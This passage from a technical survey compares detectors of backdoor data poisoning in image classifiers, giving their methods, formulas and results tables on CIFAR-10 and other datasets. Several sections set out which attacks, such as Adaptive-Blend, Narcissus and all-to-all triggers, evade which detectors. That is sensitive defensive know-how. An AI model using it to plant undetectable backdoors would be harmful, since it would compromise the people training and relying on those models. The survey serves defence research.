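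Clean images from the target class may cause many of these errors, because a shift towards "airplane" cannot change the label of an airplane. These images make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, which is close to the lowest FPRs on that dataset (10% to 12%). This cannot be the full explanation, since the FPR was higher on GTSRB, where the data is split among 43 classes.

Li and colleagues attribute the shift to "neuron bias", in which training leaves parts of the network inclined towards certain classes. With dropout, the features of a clean image and its poisoned version became nearly identical, as this explanation implies. However, a model trained without a backdoor also showed a shift, with about 60% of the changed labels going to one class. On Tiny ImageNet, most shifts were to a class other than the target. PSBD can still detect poisoned samples there, because it relies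 only on their predictions being more stable than those of clean samples.

### One image, fifteen corruptions

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested images under 15 common kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. Clean images lost their correct labels at roughly similar severity levels for most kinds of damage. Poisoned images kept the target label very well under some kinds but lost it quickly under others.

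TeCo records the lowest severity at which each kind of damage changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers, and a high score suggests that the image is poisoned. With five kinds of damage, a clean image might give 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4, for a score of 0.63. A poisoned image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, for a score of 2.45.

TeCo screens inputs using only predicted labels. Its average AUROC was 94.3% across seven attacks, five datasets and several networks. It needs up to 75 extra predictions per image, and with a fixed threshold of 1 it classified only about 79% of images correctly.

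The five detectors therefore differ considerably in what they require:

| Detector | What it disturbs | Clean images needed | Model access | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Pixel brightness | None, or about 100 per class | Labels only | Screening inputs |
| MSPC | Brightness of a masked image | None | Full | Cleaning training sets |
| IBD-PSC | Batch normalisation parameters | 100, labelled | Full | Screening inputs |
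| PSBD | Values inside the network | 5% of training set size, unlabelled | Full | Cleaning training sets |
| TeCo | Image quality, in 15 ways | None | Labels only | Screening inputs |

To use an input-screening method on a training set, a defender can first train a model on that set, as Hou and colleagues did. But good results on new inputs may not carry over, because the model has already learned the clean training images and may classify them more stably than new images.

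### When do poisoned images react more?

The choice between measuring features and measuring labels does not explain why poisoned images change more in some tests and clean images change more in others. Hou and colleagues plotted the features of BadNets images before and after scaling the pixels or the parameters, and clean images moved further than poisoned ones in both cases. FCT also measures features, but it uses rotation, and there the poisoned images move further. The plots are two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

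The labels of poisoned images can also be either more or less stable than those of clean images. In Pal and colleagues' tests of SPC, the AUROC was 33.1% for Adaptive-Blend and 35.2% for DFST. Values this far below 50% mean that the poisoned images usually changed labels more readily than the clean ones.

Changing the disturbance has a much clearer effect. Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with random noise and still counted how often the label stayed the same. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell only from 97.1% to 93.9%. For WaNet it fell from 91.8% to 49.7%, and for ISSBA from 94.5% to 42.1%. They suspect that noise damages the faint triggers used by WaNet and ISSBA, which cover the whole image. However, they trained the models for the noise test to respond to noise much as an unpoisoned model would, which may have contributed to the drop. TeCo's results do not have this problem,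 since the same poisoned images were robust to some kinds of damage and fragile to others.

The reaction of clean images matters as well, because every detector compares the two groups. For a detector that looks at labels, there are four cases:

| | Most clean images keep their label | Most clean images lose their label |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger still works** | Both groups are stable, so there is little to detect | Poisoned images are more stable |
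| **Trigger stops working** | Poisoned images are less stable | Both groups change, so there is little to detect |

SCALE-UP's suspected weakness on GTSRB belongs in the top left, and its good results on BadNets belong in the top right. Clean-label attacks complicate the bottom row for the same reason they were difficult for FCT. Features can help when both groups change, because FCT compares how far the images move. The choice of measurement therefore affects the strength of the signal, even if it doesn't determine the direction.

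IBD-PSC and PSBD don't alter the trigger's pixels, which may be why their results vary less between attacks than SCALE-UP's. For them to work, the network's response to the trigger has to survive the perturbation.

This account combines experiments on different models. A direct test would take one backdoored model, apply disturbances that break the trigger and others that preserve it, and measure both features and labels each time.

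A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which end of the ranking to flag. On Adaptive-Blend, SPC with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 4.2% of the poisoned samples and 18.2% of the clean ones, so deleting the flagged images would have raised the poison rate. TeCo avoids this choice by measuring how uneven the reactions are, but an attacker who controls training can make those reactions more even. When Liu and colleagues did this with ISSBA on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 86.8% to 59.1%. The ASR was still 91.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only about three percentage points. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed above 91%.

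## What other signals do recent detectors use?

Confusion Training alters the training run, whereas the detectors above alter an image or a finished model and then check the prediction. Qi and colleagues argue that a defender who trains an ordinary model and inspects it afterwards lets the attacker decide how visible the backdoor is. The defender can instead choose a training procedure that makes the model treat poisoned and clean samples differently, even if this makes the model useless as a classifier.

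### Making ordinary features useless

In Confusion Training, the defender trains a model on the suspect data mixed with clean reference images that have deliberately wrong labels. A clean frog might be labelled "ship" at one step and "horse" at another, so the model can no longer use a frog's appearance to predict "frog". But no reference image contains the red-square trigger, so the model can still learn that a red square means "airplane". The defender then flags as suspicious the samples whose labels the model still predicts.

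Each step takes one batch of suspect images and one batch of reference images, and lowers

[ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) ℓ(reference images, wrong labels)] / λ

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the wrong labels have 95% of the weight. They draw new wrong labels at every step, because a network could memorise fixed ones and would then fit the whole suspect dataset as well.

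They also make sure no reference image gets its correct label by accident, which pushes the model's accuracy on clean images below chance. In principle this requires labelled reference images, but in practice they use the labels that the ordinary backdoored model predicts, so an unlabelled set is enough.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect dataset.
2. Continue training it for 6,000 steps on the mixed batches.
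3. Rank all suspect samples by loss, keep those with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 1 with only these. The share kept falls from a half to a fifth and eventually to a hundredth of the dataset.
4. After six rounds, check whether the features in each class form two groups, one that the model still fits and one that it does not.
5. In the classes that fail this check, flag every sample whose label the model still predicts.

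On CIFAR-10, the last round trains on only 500 images. If the ranking works, the poison rate rises with each round, which strengthens the backdoor and leaves the model fewer ordinary images to learn from. The ranking always covers the full dataset, so a poisoned sample that drops out in one round can return in the next.

Confusion Training's six rounds take only about twice as long as one ordinary training run, because most of them use little data. On one 2080 Ti graphics card, it took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for Spectral Signatures. It was reliable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which are harder to train. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a ResNet-18 and trained a much larger vision transformer on the cleaned data.

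The size of the reference set mainly affects false alarms. With 2,000 reference images, the FPR on poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets was between 0.3% and 3.5%. With 250, it was between 2.0% and 21.4%, although accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%.

### When the trigger looks like the target class

Confusion Training depends on a model being able to learn the trigger after ordinary features have stopped predicting labels. This may not hold if the trigger resembles those features, as the noise in Narcissus seems to do. If the target class is "bird", every reference image of a bird trains the model not to associate a bird's features with that label, and the model may well stop associating the noise with it too.

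Gao and colleagues found that Confusion Training caught only three of the 25 poisoned samples from Narcissus (12%) and flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. The rarity of the poisoned samples may have contributed to the failure. Correct labels alone do not explain it, because Confusion Training found every poisoned sample from Label-Consistent and SIG, which are also clean-label attacks. The triggers in those two attacks add something that ordinary images of the target class do not have.

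Qi and colleagues tested two existing attacks that fit the assumption poorly. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next, so the model has to recognise the object before it can give the attacker's label. Confusion Training still found 86.6% of the poisoned samples. The second attack uses rotation as the trigger, which adds no pattern to the image, and Confusion Training found 83.6% of those samples. Retraining on the cleaned data left an ASR of 5.7% for the all-to-all attack and 7.2% for rotation. Neither attack was designed to evade Confusion Training, so one that was might be more successful.

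Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later compared several detectors in *SCR* and reported that Confusion Training found none of the poisoned samples from Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues had found 96.2% with the same method. The smaller reference set in the later test, 300 images instead of 2,000, probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues still found 92.7% with 250. An exact zero suggests that the class check in step 4 missed the target class, since the method cannot flag any sample in a class that the check misses.

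### The record of losses during training

Telltale uses the history of each sample's loss over the whole training run. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for unusually low losses, but Gao and colleagues found that these do not appear in every attack. The loss on poisoned samples was always lower than on clean ones for a simple white-square trigger, often higher for a partial backdoor, and always higher for Narcissus. They therefore assume only that the loss histories of poisoned and clean samples differ in some way.

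The defender trains an ordinary model, records every sample's loss after each epoch, and discards the losses from before the validation loss levels off. In a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, this left the losses from epoch 93 onwards. A small recurrent network (an LSTM encoder) then compresses each sample's remaining losses to reduce noise.

Next, Telltale applies a fast Fourier transform, which describes a series of numbers as a sum of waves. For a compressed record z₀, ..., z_{N−1}, it computes

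Z_k = Σ z_n e^{−2πikn/N}

The amplitude |Z_k| measures how strong the wave at frequency k is, and the phase measures where in its cycle the wave starts. The series (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) have the same amplitudes, (1.2, 0, 0.8, 0), and differ only in phase.

Gao and colleagues say that the Fourier transform makes the two groups easier to separate. The transform alone does not change the distance between two series, apart from a constant factor, so the gain must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate numbers, which changes the distances.

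The last step uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. A region counts as dense if at least four points lie within a distance of 5. DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so it can put a clean dataset into a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues used k-means with two clusters instead, the method flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

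They also removed other parts of the method in turn, using CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison rate:

| Version | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Losses from all epochs | 90.2% | 2.13% |
| No LSTM encoder | 85.2% | 35.3% |
| No Fourier transform | 83.3% | 40.1% |
| Neither encoder nor transform | 68.5% | 47.1% |

Every part appears to help, but the benefits may be smaller than those shown in the table. Removing a step changes the distances between samples, so a radius of 5 that suits the full method may not suit the reduced versions.

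Telltale needs no clean reference set. It needs validation data only to show when training has levelled off, so part of the suspect dataset should be enough. The computation is mainly one ordinary training run, plus training the encoder and clustering the records. The Narcissus test needed far more training, with 400 epochs at a batch size of 4, which is 5 million updates on CIFAR-10. A defender who did not suspect Narcissus would have no reason to train this way.

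Telltale missed 67 poisoned WaNet images. The backdoored model had not learned 40 of these properly, since it did not assign them to the target class. The model also misclassified 61 of the 104 clean images that Telltale flagged by mistake. Telltale may therefore raise more false alarms on a dataset with many ambiguous images or accidental labelling errors.

Gao and colleagues used Adaptive-Blend with a poison rate of 0.3% as an adaptive test. Telltale found 95.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged 2.0% of the clean ones, whereas ASSET found 65.3% and flagged 24.6%. This attack hides poisoned samples in the feature representation, which Telltale does not use. An attack that tried to make the losses look normal would be a harder test.

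### Collecting signals from every layer

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that many detectors rely on the hidden assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features. The assumption is reasonable when every poisoned sample has the same target label, but not in an all-to-all attack. It also fails in an untargeted attack, which gives each poisoned sample a random wrong label.

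In tests, the attack success rate of ordinary BadNets and WaNet attacks approached 100% within ten epochs, while that of the all-to-all and untargeted versions lagged behind accuracy on clean images. In those two versions, the part of the image that influenced the prediction was also larger than for clean images, whereas Cognitive Distillation relies on it being smaller.

Hou and colleagues found that the layers where poisoned and clean samples separate differ between attacks, so FLARE collects values from every hidden layer. Each hidden layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where a certain pattern occurs in the image. FLARE puts the maps on a common scale using statistics stored in the batch normalisation layers, takes one abnormally high or low value from each map, and joins these values into one vector per image.

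FLARE then reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and divides the whole dataset into two clusters. The last layers of a classifier mostly separate images by class, such as frogs from ships, so FLARE leaves out as many of these layers as needed to keep clean images of all classes in one cluster.

The more stable cluster counts as poisoned. Stability is the difference between the density at which a cluster first appears and the density at which it breaks into smaller ones. For example, a cluster that appears at density 2 and breaks up at density 9 has a stability of 7. Poisoned samples share the features of the trigger, so they should form the more compact and stable group.

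FLARE needs no clean data. Beyond one ordinary training run, the main work is to pass every image through the network once and cluster the results. The difficulty is choosing the right cluster. In Yang and colleagues' tests, FLARE missed nearly all poisoned samples in several attacks, and in many of these cases its false positive rate was close to 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. A single class makes up those same shares of the three datasets, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. FLARE probably labelled one clean class as the poisoned cluster because the class-specific features it tries to exclude were still present.

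Hou and colleagues report that FLARE resists adaptive attacks, but Yang and colleagues found that it caught only 1% of the poisoned samples against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10.

### Learning the backdoor first

HARVEY relies on the assumption rejected in the FLARE paper. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that some earlier defences train a reference model on samples that look clean and use it to recognise other clean samples. HARVEY instead trains a model to learn the backdoor well and little else. Any sample whose label this model predicts confidently is probably poisoned.

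They score samples with a loss called reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label y equals

C(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability the model gives to that label and C is a constant. The loss runs from 0 to C, and a cut-off of C/2 separates samples with p_y above one half from the rest. Zhao and Wressnegger consider this loss better for splitting a dataset than ordinary cross-entropy, −log p_y. But both fall as p_y rises, so they rank the samples identically. The choice can matter only where the method uses a cut-off value, because reverse cross-entropy has a fixed range.

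HARVEY works in four stages:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, and treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Train a new model on the suspects for ten epochs, then spend one epoch unlearning the other samples. Split the whole dataset again at C/2, take the lowest-loss half of the new suspects, and repeat.
3. Use the model from the first round of stage 2 to pick out clean samples that are still among the suspects.
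4. Train the final model on everything that now counts as clean.

If a dataset has a 10% poison rate and all the poisoned samples fall in the low-loss half, the next model trains on that half, which has a 20% poison rate. It therefore learns the backdoor more strongly and separates the samples better in the following round. In the example that Zhao and Wressnegger plot, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

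The last model is so biased towards the target class that it also labels clean airplanes "airplane", which leaves most of them among the suspected samples. Stage 3 corrects this by using the first model, which has learned enough about ordinary features to distinguish the clean airplanes from the poisoned samples.

The method needs no clean data. It also doesn't fix in advance how many samples to flag, unlike D-ST, which always flags 5%. By a rough count, the initial training and ten rounds together take at most about as much computation as 80 ordinary epochs, and training the final model takes another 100. In tests against six attacks, mostly with a 10% poison rate, the attack success rate after retraining stayed below 2%.

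In later slides for *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger rate their own method as having failed against Adaptive-Blend, which they define as an ASR of at least 50%. This fits the assumption, since the attack deliberately makes the trigger harder to learn. Narcissus might be a similar problem. If its poisoned samples have higher losses than clean ones, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, stage 1 could put them in the wrong half and stage 2 would then unlearn them.

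Their newer method, ABCS, sums the model's uncertainty about each sample over many epochs and trains only on the most uncertain samples, for example 40% or 50% of the dataset. Models tend to have low uncertainty about poisoned samples, so few of those should remain. In the slides, ABCS is not rated as having failed against any of the eight attacks tested, including Adaptive-Blend. But because it does not try to separate poisoned from clean samples precisely, it also discards many clean ones, so it is of little use for identifying which samples the attacker altered.

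### Subtracting what clean images can explain

SCR again uses the feature representation, and is designed to remove the ordinary variation that hides poisoned samples there. Images of airplanes, for example, differ in shape, colour and background, and these differences can be larger than the effect of a trigger. Yang and colleagues rebuild each image's features from those of clean reference images with the same label, then examine the part that this reconstruction misses.

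For an image with features h and reference features h₁ʳ, h₂ʳ and so on, SCR finds weights α_j that minimise

‖h − Σ α_j h_jʳ‖² + λ‖α‖²

The weights α_j are non-negative and sum to 1, and λ discourages reliance on a few references. The residual is r = h − Σ α_j h_jʳ.

Suppose two clean airplanes have the features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and λ is 0. A third clean airplane with the features (1, 3, 0) is one quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, so its residual is zero. Two poisoned images with the features (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have the same residual, (0, 0, 2).

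Real clean images also leave residuals, because a few references cannot cover every kind of airplane. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images share. It models the residuals in each class as a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred at zero and one at an unknown point u. SCR treats a class as suspicious if its u is much longer than the median for all classes. Within a suspicious class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u. In the example, the poisoned images score 2 and the clean one scores 0.

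The residual's direction matters more than its size. When Yang and colleagues scored images by size alone, the average true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. It fell to 18.1% when they compared each image with its nearest reference instead of a mixture.

SCR sets the threshold for each suspicious class from the scores of the reference images, and aims to flag about 1% of the clean images in that class. The actual share seems to be far higher. Across the whole dataset, the average FPR was 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 0.43% on CIFAR-100. If SCR flagged images only in the target class, it flagged about a fifth of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and about two-fifths on CIFAR-100. After retraining on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the target class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned samples.

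When Yang and colleagues skipped the class check and scored every class, SCR's false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. A likely reason, they suggest, is that SCR fits the direction to the same images it then scores, so even clean images can line up with it by chance. With the check in place, SCR removed nothing from clean copies of the three datasets.

The check also limits which attacks SCR can find, because it assumes a single target class. An all-to-all attack would probably shift every class, so none would stand out from the median.

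The method needs about 30 labelled clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. It involves training a model once in the ordinary way, running a small optimisation for each image and fitting the mixtures.

Against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, SCR found 98.6% of the poisoned samples and flagged 3.6% of the clean ones. An attacker could try to prevent a shared shift by giving each image a different trigger, as SSBA does. SCR still found all of SSBA's poisoned samples, perhaps because the network learns something that the triggers have in common.

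### Assumptions and requirements

The last column gives the share of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned samples that each method found on CIFAR-10, except for HARVEY, for which only the effect on the backdoor is known. Poison rates and other settings differ between tests.

| Detector | Main assumption | Clean data | Computation before the final model | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion Training | The model can learn the trigger without ordinary features | 2,000 images, unlabelled | About two training runs | 96.2%, but 0% in Yang and colleagues' test |
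| Telltale | Poisoned samples have a different loss record late in training | None | One training run, an encoder and clustering | 95.3% |
| FLARE | Poisoned samples form the more stable of two clusters | None | One training run and clustering | 1.0% in Yang and colleagues' test |
| HARVEY | Poisoned samples are easier to learn than clean ones | None | Up to about 80 epochs | Backdoor survived, ASR at least 50% |
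| SCR | One target class, with a shift that clean images cannot explain | 30 images per class, labelled | One training run and a small optimisation per image | 98.6% |

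## Which detector finds which kind of attack?

None of the FCT, Cognitive Distillation and ASSET papers tests the other two methods. FCT came first, but the other two papers use other baselines, mostly older ones. The ASSET paper reports TPR and FPR at the method's own cut-off, while the Cognitive Distillation paper mainly reports AUROC. Any direct comparison has to come from later papers that use these methods as baselines.

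### ASSET on seven attacks

Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of seven attacks, using the poison rate from the paper that proposed the attack. They gave the same 1,000 clean images to every detector that could use them. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, in percent:

| Attack | Poison rate | ASSET | Confusion Training | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
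| BadNets | 5% | 99.5 / 0.55 | 99.0 / 3.72 | SPECTRE 96.9 / 0.28 |
| Blended | 5% | 100 / 0.00 | 98.1 / 4.53 | SPECTRE 99.8 / 2.64 |
| WaNet | 10% | 90.7 / 8.09 | 95.8 / 2.64 | Beatrix 82.2 / 0.53 |
| ISSBA | 1% | 95.6 / 0.36 | 96.6 / 4.37 | SPECTRE 80.2 / 0.71 |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 96.2 / 0.75 | 100 / 9.01 | STRIP 100 / 0.85 |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 96.6 / 0.39 | 95.2 / 5.44 | SPECTRE 99.4 / 0.51 |
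| Narcissus | 0.05% | 92.0 / 0.34 | 0.0 / 5.54 | Beatrix 12.0 / 1.97 |
| Average | | 95.8 / 1.49 | 83.5 / 5.03 | Beatrix 70.4 / 1.50 |

ASSET's lead in average TPR comes entirely from Narcissus. On the other six attacks, Confusion Training averages 97.5% and ASSET 96.4%, but ASSET wrongly flags fewer clean samples, 1.7% on average against 5.0%. On WaNet, Confusion Training does better on both measures.

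The Narcissus result is still important, although it comes from only 25 poisoned images. ASSET found 23 of them, Beatrix found three, and the other six detectors found none.

Some older detectors did very well on particular attacks and very badly on others. STRIP found every sample poisoned by the Label-Consistent attack but only 5% of those poisoned by WaNet. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE found about 1% of WaNet's poisoned samples while flagging 16.6% of the clean ones.

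A detector with a high TPR didn't always stop the attack. Confusion Training missed fewer than 50 of the 2,500 Blended samples, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 31.3%. After filtering with ASSET, every ASR was below 10%.

### Cognitive Distillation on twelve attacks

The table gives the AUROC in percent for eleven attacks that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the training data and averaged each score over six network architectures. CD-L is the version of Cognitive Distillation that compares logits.

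| Attack | CD-L | Best older detector |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.03 | STRIP 97.89 |
| Trojan | 96.91 | Frequency 93.82 |
| Dynamic | 97.97 | Frequency 97.82 |
| Blended | 93.47 | Anti-Backdoor Learning 88.17 |
| SIG | 96.91 | Anti-Backdoor Learning 97.42 |
| FC | 99.17 | Frequency 98.65 |
| Label-Consistent | 98.75 | Frequency 98.85 |
| WaNet | 95.69 | Frequency 96.31 |
| Smooth | 91.09 | Activation Clustering 82.11 |
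| Nashville | 98.10 | Activation Clustering 89.26 |
| DFST | 88.96 | Anti-Backdoor Learning 89.10 |

CD-L beat the older detectors on six attacks and came second on the other five. Its clearest leads, about nine points each, were on the Nashville filter and on Smooth, whose trigger contains only low frequencies. Huang and colleagues count both as style attacks, along with DFST, where CD-L had no lead. CD-L scored at least 99% in all three further tests on GTSRB and an ImageNet subset, which raised its overall average to 96.45%.

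For a defender who doesn't know the attack, a detector's lowest score across attacks may matter more than its average. CD-L never fell below 88.9% on CIFAR-10, whereas every older detector fell below 70% on at least one attack. The frequency detector was close to chance on Smooth (51.3%), which lacks the high-frequency artefacts it detects. STRIP was close to chance on all three style attacks, at 52% to 59%.

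### The activation-gradient detector

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses ASSET and Cognitive Distillation as baselines for a new detector, AGPD. A backdoored model gives a clean airplane and a poisoned frog the same label although the images have little in common, so Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the model must move them towards that label in different directions.

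To measure the direction, AGPD calculates how much the logit for the image's label would rise if the values in each feature map rose slightly. For feature map c, with height H and width W, this is

g_c(x) = (1/HW) Σ ∂f_y(x)/∂h_c,ij

where f_y is the logit for label y and h_c,ij is the value in row i and column j of the map. The results for all the maps in a layer form a vector. AGPD compares the directions of these vectors and ignores their lengths.

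AGPD takes a clean reference image from each class and finds the training image in that class whose vector points furthest away from the reference. Let θ₀ be the angle between an image's vector and that of the reference, and θ* the angle between the image's vector and that of the furthest image. The spread of a class with n images is

ρ = √[(1/n) Σ (cos θ₀ − cos θ*)²]

If all the vectors lie within 10° of one another, ρ is at most about 0.015. If half point one way and the other half at right angles to it, ρ is 1. The target class contains both clean and poisoned images, so its ρ should be unusually large.

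AGPD treats a class as a target if its ρ is far above the median, and it uses the layer in which a class stands out most. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so there may be no class that stands out. In that case AGPD uses a fixed limit of 0.3, which separated target classes from clean ones in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Within a target class, AGPD gives each image the score

s = (1 − cos θ*) / [(1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀)]

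and removes images that score below 0.05. Suppose all the vectors lie in one plane and the furthest is at 90° to the reference. An image at 20° scores 0.92 and stays, while one at 80° scores 0.02 and goes. One at 70° scores 0.08 and survives the first round. After the more extreme images have gone, it may itself be the furthest, with a score of 0. AGPD repeats the process until the class is empty, then looks back for the round at which the scores had largely stopped changing.

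The method needs at least one clean image per class, and Yuan and colleagues used ten in their main tests. It requires one ordinary training run and also has to compute gradients in every layer, which they acknowledge could be computationally demanding for large models.

The main CIFAR-10 test covered twelve attacks on a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18. On average, AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned samples and flagged 0.2% of the clean ones. Cognitive Distillation found 76.8% and flagged 32.2%. ASSET found 20.3% and flagged 34.6%, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. With BadNets, ASSET found 3.2% of the poisoned samples and flagged 47.7% of the clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would have raised the poisoned share of the dataset from 10% to 17%.

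These ASSET figures probably don't reflect how the method normally behaves, because they completely contradict Pan and colleagues' figures. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the different network affected ASSET.

Cognitive Distillation also did worse than in Huang and colleagues' tests, and its threshold does not fully explain why. Every clean image that a score-based detector flags ranks as more suspicious than every poisoned image it misses. At least FPR × (1 − TPR) of all clean–poisoned pairs are therefore in the wrong order, which means that

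AUROC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR)

In Yuan and colleagues' test on WaNet, Cognitive Distillation flagged 86.9% of the poisoned samples and 79.8% of the clean ones. With those rates, its AUROC could have been at most 89.5%, whereas Huang and colleagues reported 95.7%.

### Five sets of results side by side

Five papers report TPRs and FPRs on CIFAR-10 for several of the detectors covered so far, and each research team also tested its own detector. Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Hou and colleagues (in the FLARE paper) and Yang and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-18. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% in dirty-label attacks and 5% in clean-label ones. Yang and colleagues mostly poisoned 1% or 5% and averaged ten runs. Every paper except Yuan and colleagues' includes Confusion Training, so its results allow a rough comparison across the other four.

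The table covers eleven detectors: ASSET, Cognitive Distillation, Confusion Training, SCALE-UP, MSPC, IBD-PSC, PSBD, Telltale, FLARE, AGPD and SCR. A detector counts as finding an attack if its TPR was at least 90% and its FPR at most 10%. Khaddaj and colleagues lost only a few points of accuracy when they deleted a tenth of the data, so the 10% FPR limit is generous but realistic. The table omits results that meet neither of its conditions.

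| Attack | Found (TPR at least 90%, FPR at most 10%) | Missed (TPR below 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET, Confusion Training; Gao and colleagues: Telltale; Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, IBD-PSC; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD; Yang and colleagues: Confusion Training, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: ASSET; Yang and colleagues: FLARE |
| Blended (full image) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET, Confusion Training; Gao and colleagues: Telltale; Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, IBD-PSC; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD; Yang and colleagues: AGPD, Confusion Training, FLARE, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: ASSET |
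| ISSBA (sample-specific) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET, Confusion Training; Gao and colleagues: Telltale; Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, IBD-PSC; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD, Cognitive Distillation; Yang and colleagues: AGPD, Confusion Training, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: ASSET; Yang and colleagues: FLARE |
| WaNet (style) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET, Confusion Training; Gao and colleagues: Telltale; Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, IBD-PSC; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD; Yang and colleagues: AGPD, Confusion Training, SCR | Hou and colleagues: SCALE-UP; Yuan and colleagues: ASSET; Yang and colleagues: FLARE |
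| Label-Consistent (clean-label) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET, Confusion Training; Hou and colleagues: FLARE, IBD-PSC; Yang and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, SCR | Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training; Yang and colleagues: AGPD |
| SIG (clean-label) | Yuan and colleagues: AGPD; Yang and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: ASSET; Yang and colleagues: PSBD |
| BAAT and COMBAT (clean-label) | Yang and colleagues: Confusion Training, SCR | Yang and colleagues: AGPD, FLARE, PSBD |
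| Narcissus (clean-label) | Pan and colleagues: ASSET; Gao and colleagues: ASSET, Telltale | Pan and colleagues: Confusion Training; Gao and colleagues: Confusion Training |
| Adaptive-Blend (hidden in feature space) | Gao and colleagues: Telltale; Yang and colleagues: AGPD, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: Cognitive Distillation; Yang and colleagues: Confusion Training, FLARE |
| Trigger that works on one source class | Gao and colleagues: Confusion Training, Telltale; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD; Yang and colleagues: AGPD, SCR | Yuan and colleagues: ASSET |
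| BadNets, all-to-all | Hou and colleagues: FLARE; Yuan and colleagues: AGPD | Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, IBD-PSC, MSPC, SCALE-UP; Yuan and colleagues: ASSET |
| BadNets, random wrong labels | Hou and colleagues: FLARE | Hou and colleagues: Confusion Training, IBD-PSC, MSPC, SCALE-UP |

None of the five papers tested FCT, which did well on BadNets but poorly on WaNet and SSBA in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

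PSBD, SCALE-UP and MSPC caught most of the standard attacks, but they are not in the "found" column because their false positive rates exceeded 10% in all single-target tests on CIFAR-10.

### Patches and full-image patterns

BadNets and Blended are the easiest attacks to detect, and recent detectors differ on them mainly in how many clean samples they wrongly flag. In Hou and colleagues' tests, SCALE-UP found at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples from both attacks but also flagged 19% to 26% of the clean samples. MSPC flagged 10% to 13% of the clean samples, IBD-PSC 4% to 6%, and FLARE almost none.

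A small patch can be harder to find than a faint pattern over the whole image. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, AGPD found 70.8% of samples with the BadNets patch and 97.8% of those with the Blended pattern. The gap was wider for Beatrix (62.4% and 96.2%) and widest for FLARE (7.0% and 97.8%). SCR also had its lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, but it still found 98.2% of the poisoned samples. A patch changes only a few pixels, so it may leave less trace in the internal values that these four detectors compare.

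STRIP, which tests whether the trigger survives an overlay, had the opposite pattern. In Yuan and colleagues' test, it found 90.2% of BadNets samples and 61.4% of Blended ones.

### Sample-specific and style triggers

Sample-specific triggers do little to hide poisoned samples from detectors that examine the model's response. In three teams' tests, Confusion Training found 96.6%, 100% and 98.2% of the samples poisoned by ISSBA (also called SSBA), an attack that uses such triggers. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Cognitive Distillation found 91.3% with a false positive rate of 3.8%, its best result on any dirty-label attack.

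Results differ most for FLARE. Hou and colleagues report that it found 99.98% of ISSBA samples with almost no false alarms, while Yang and colleagues report that it found only 0.9% and flagged half of the clean images.

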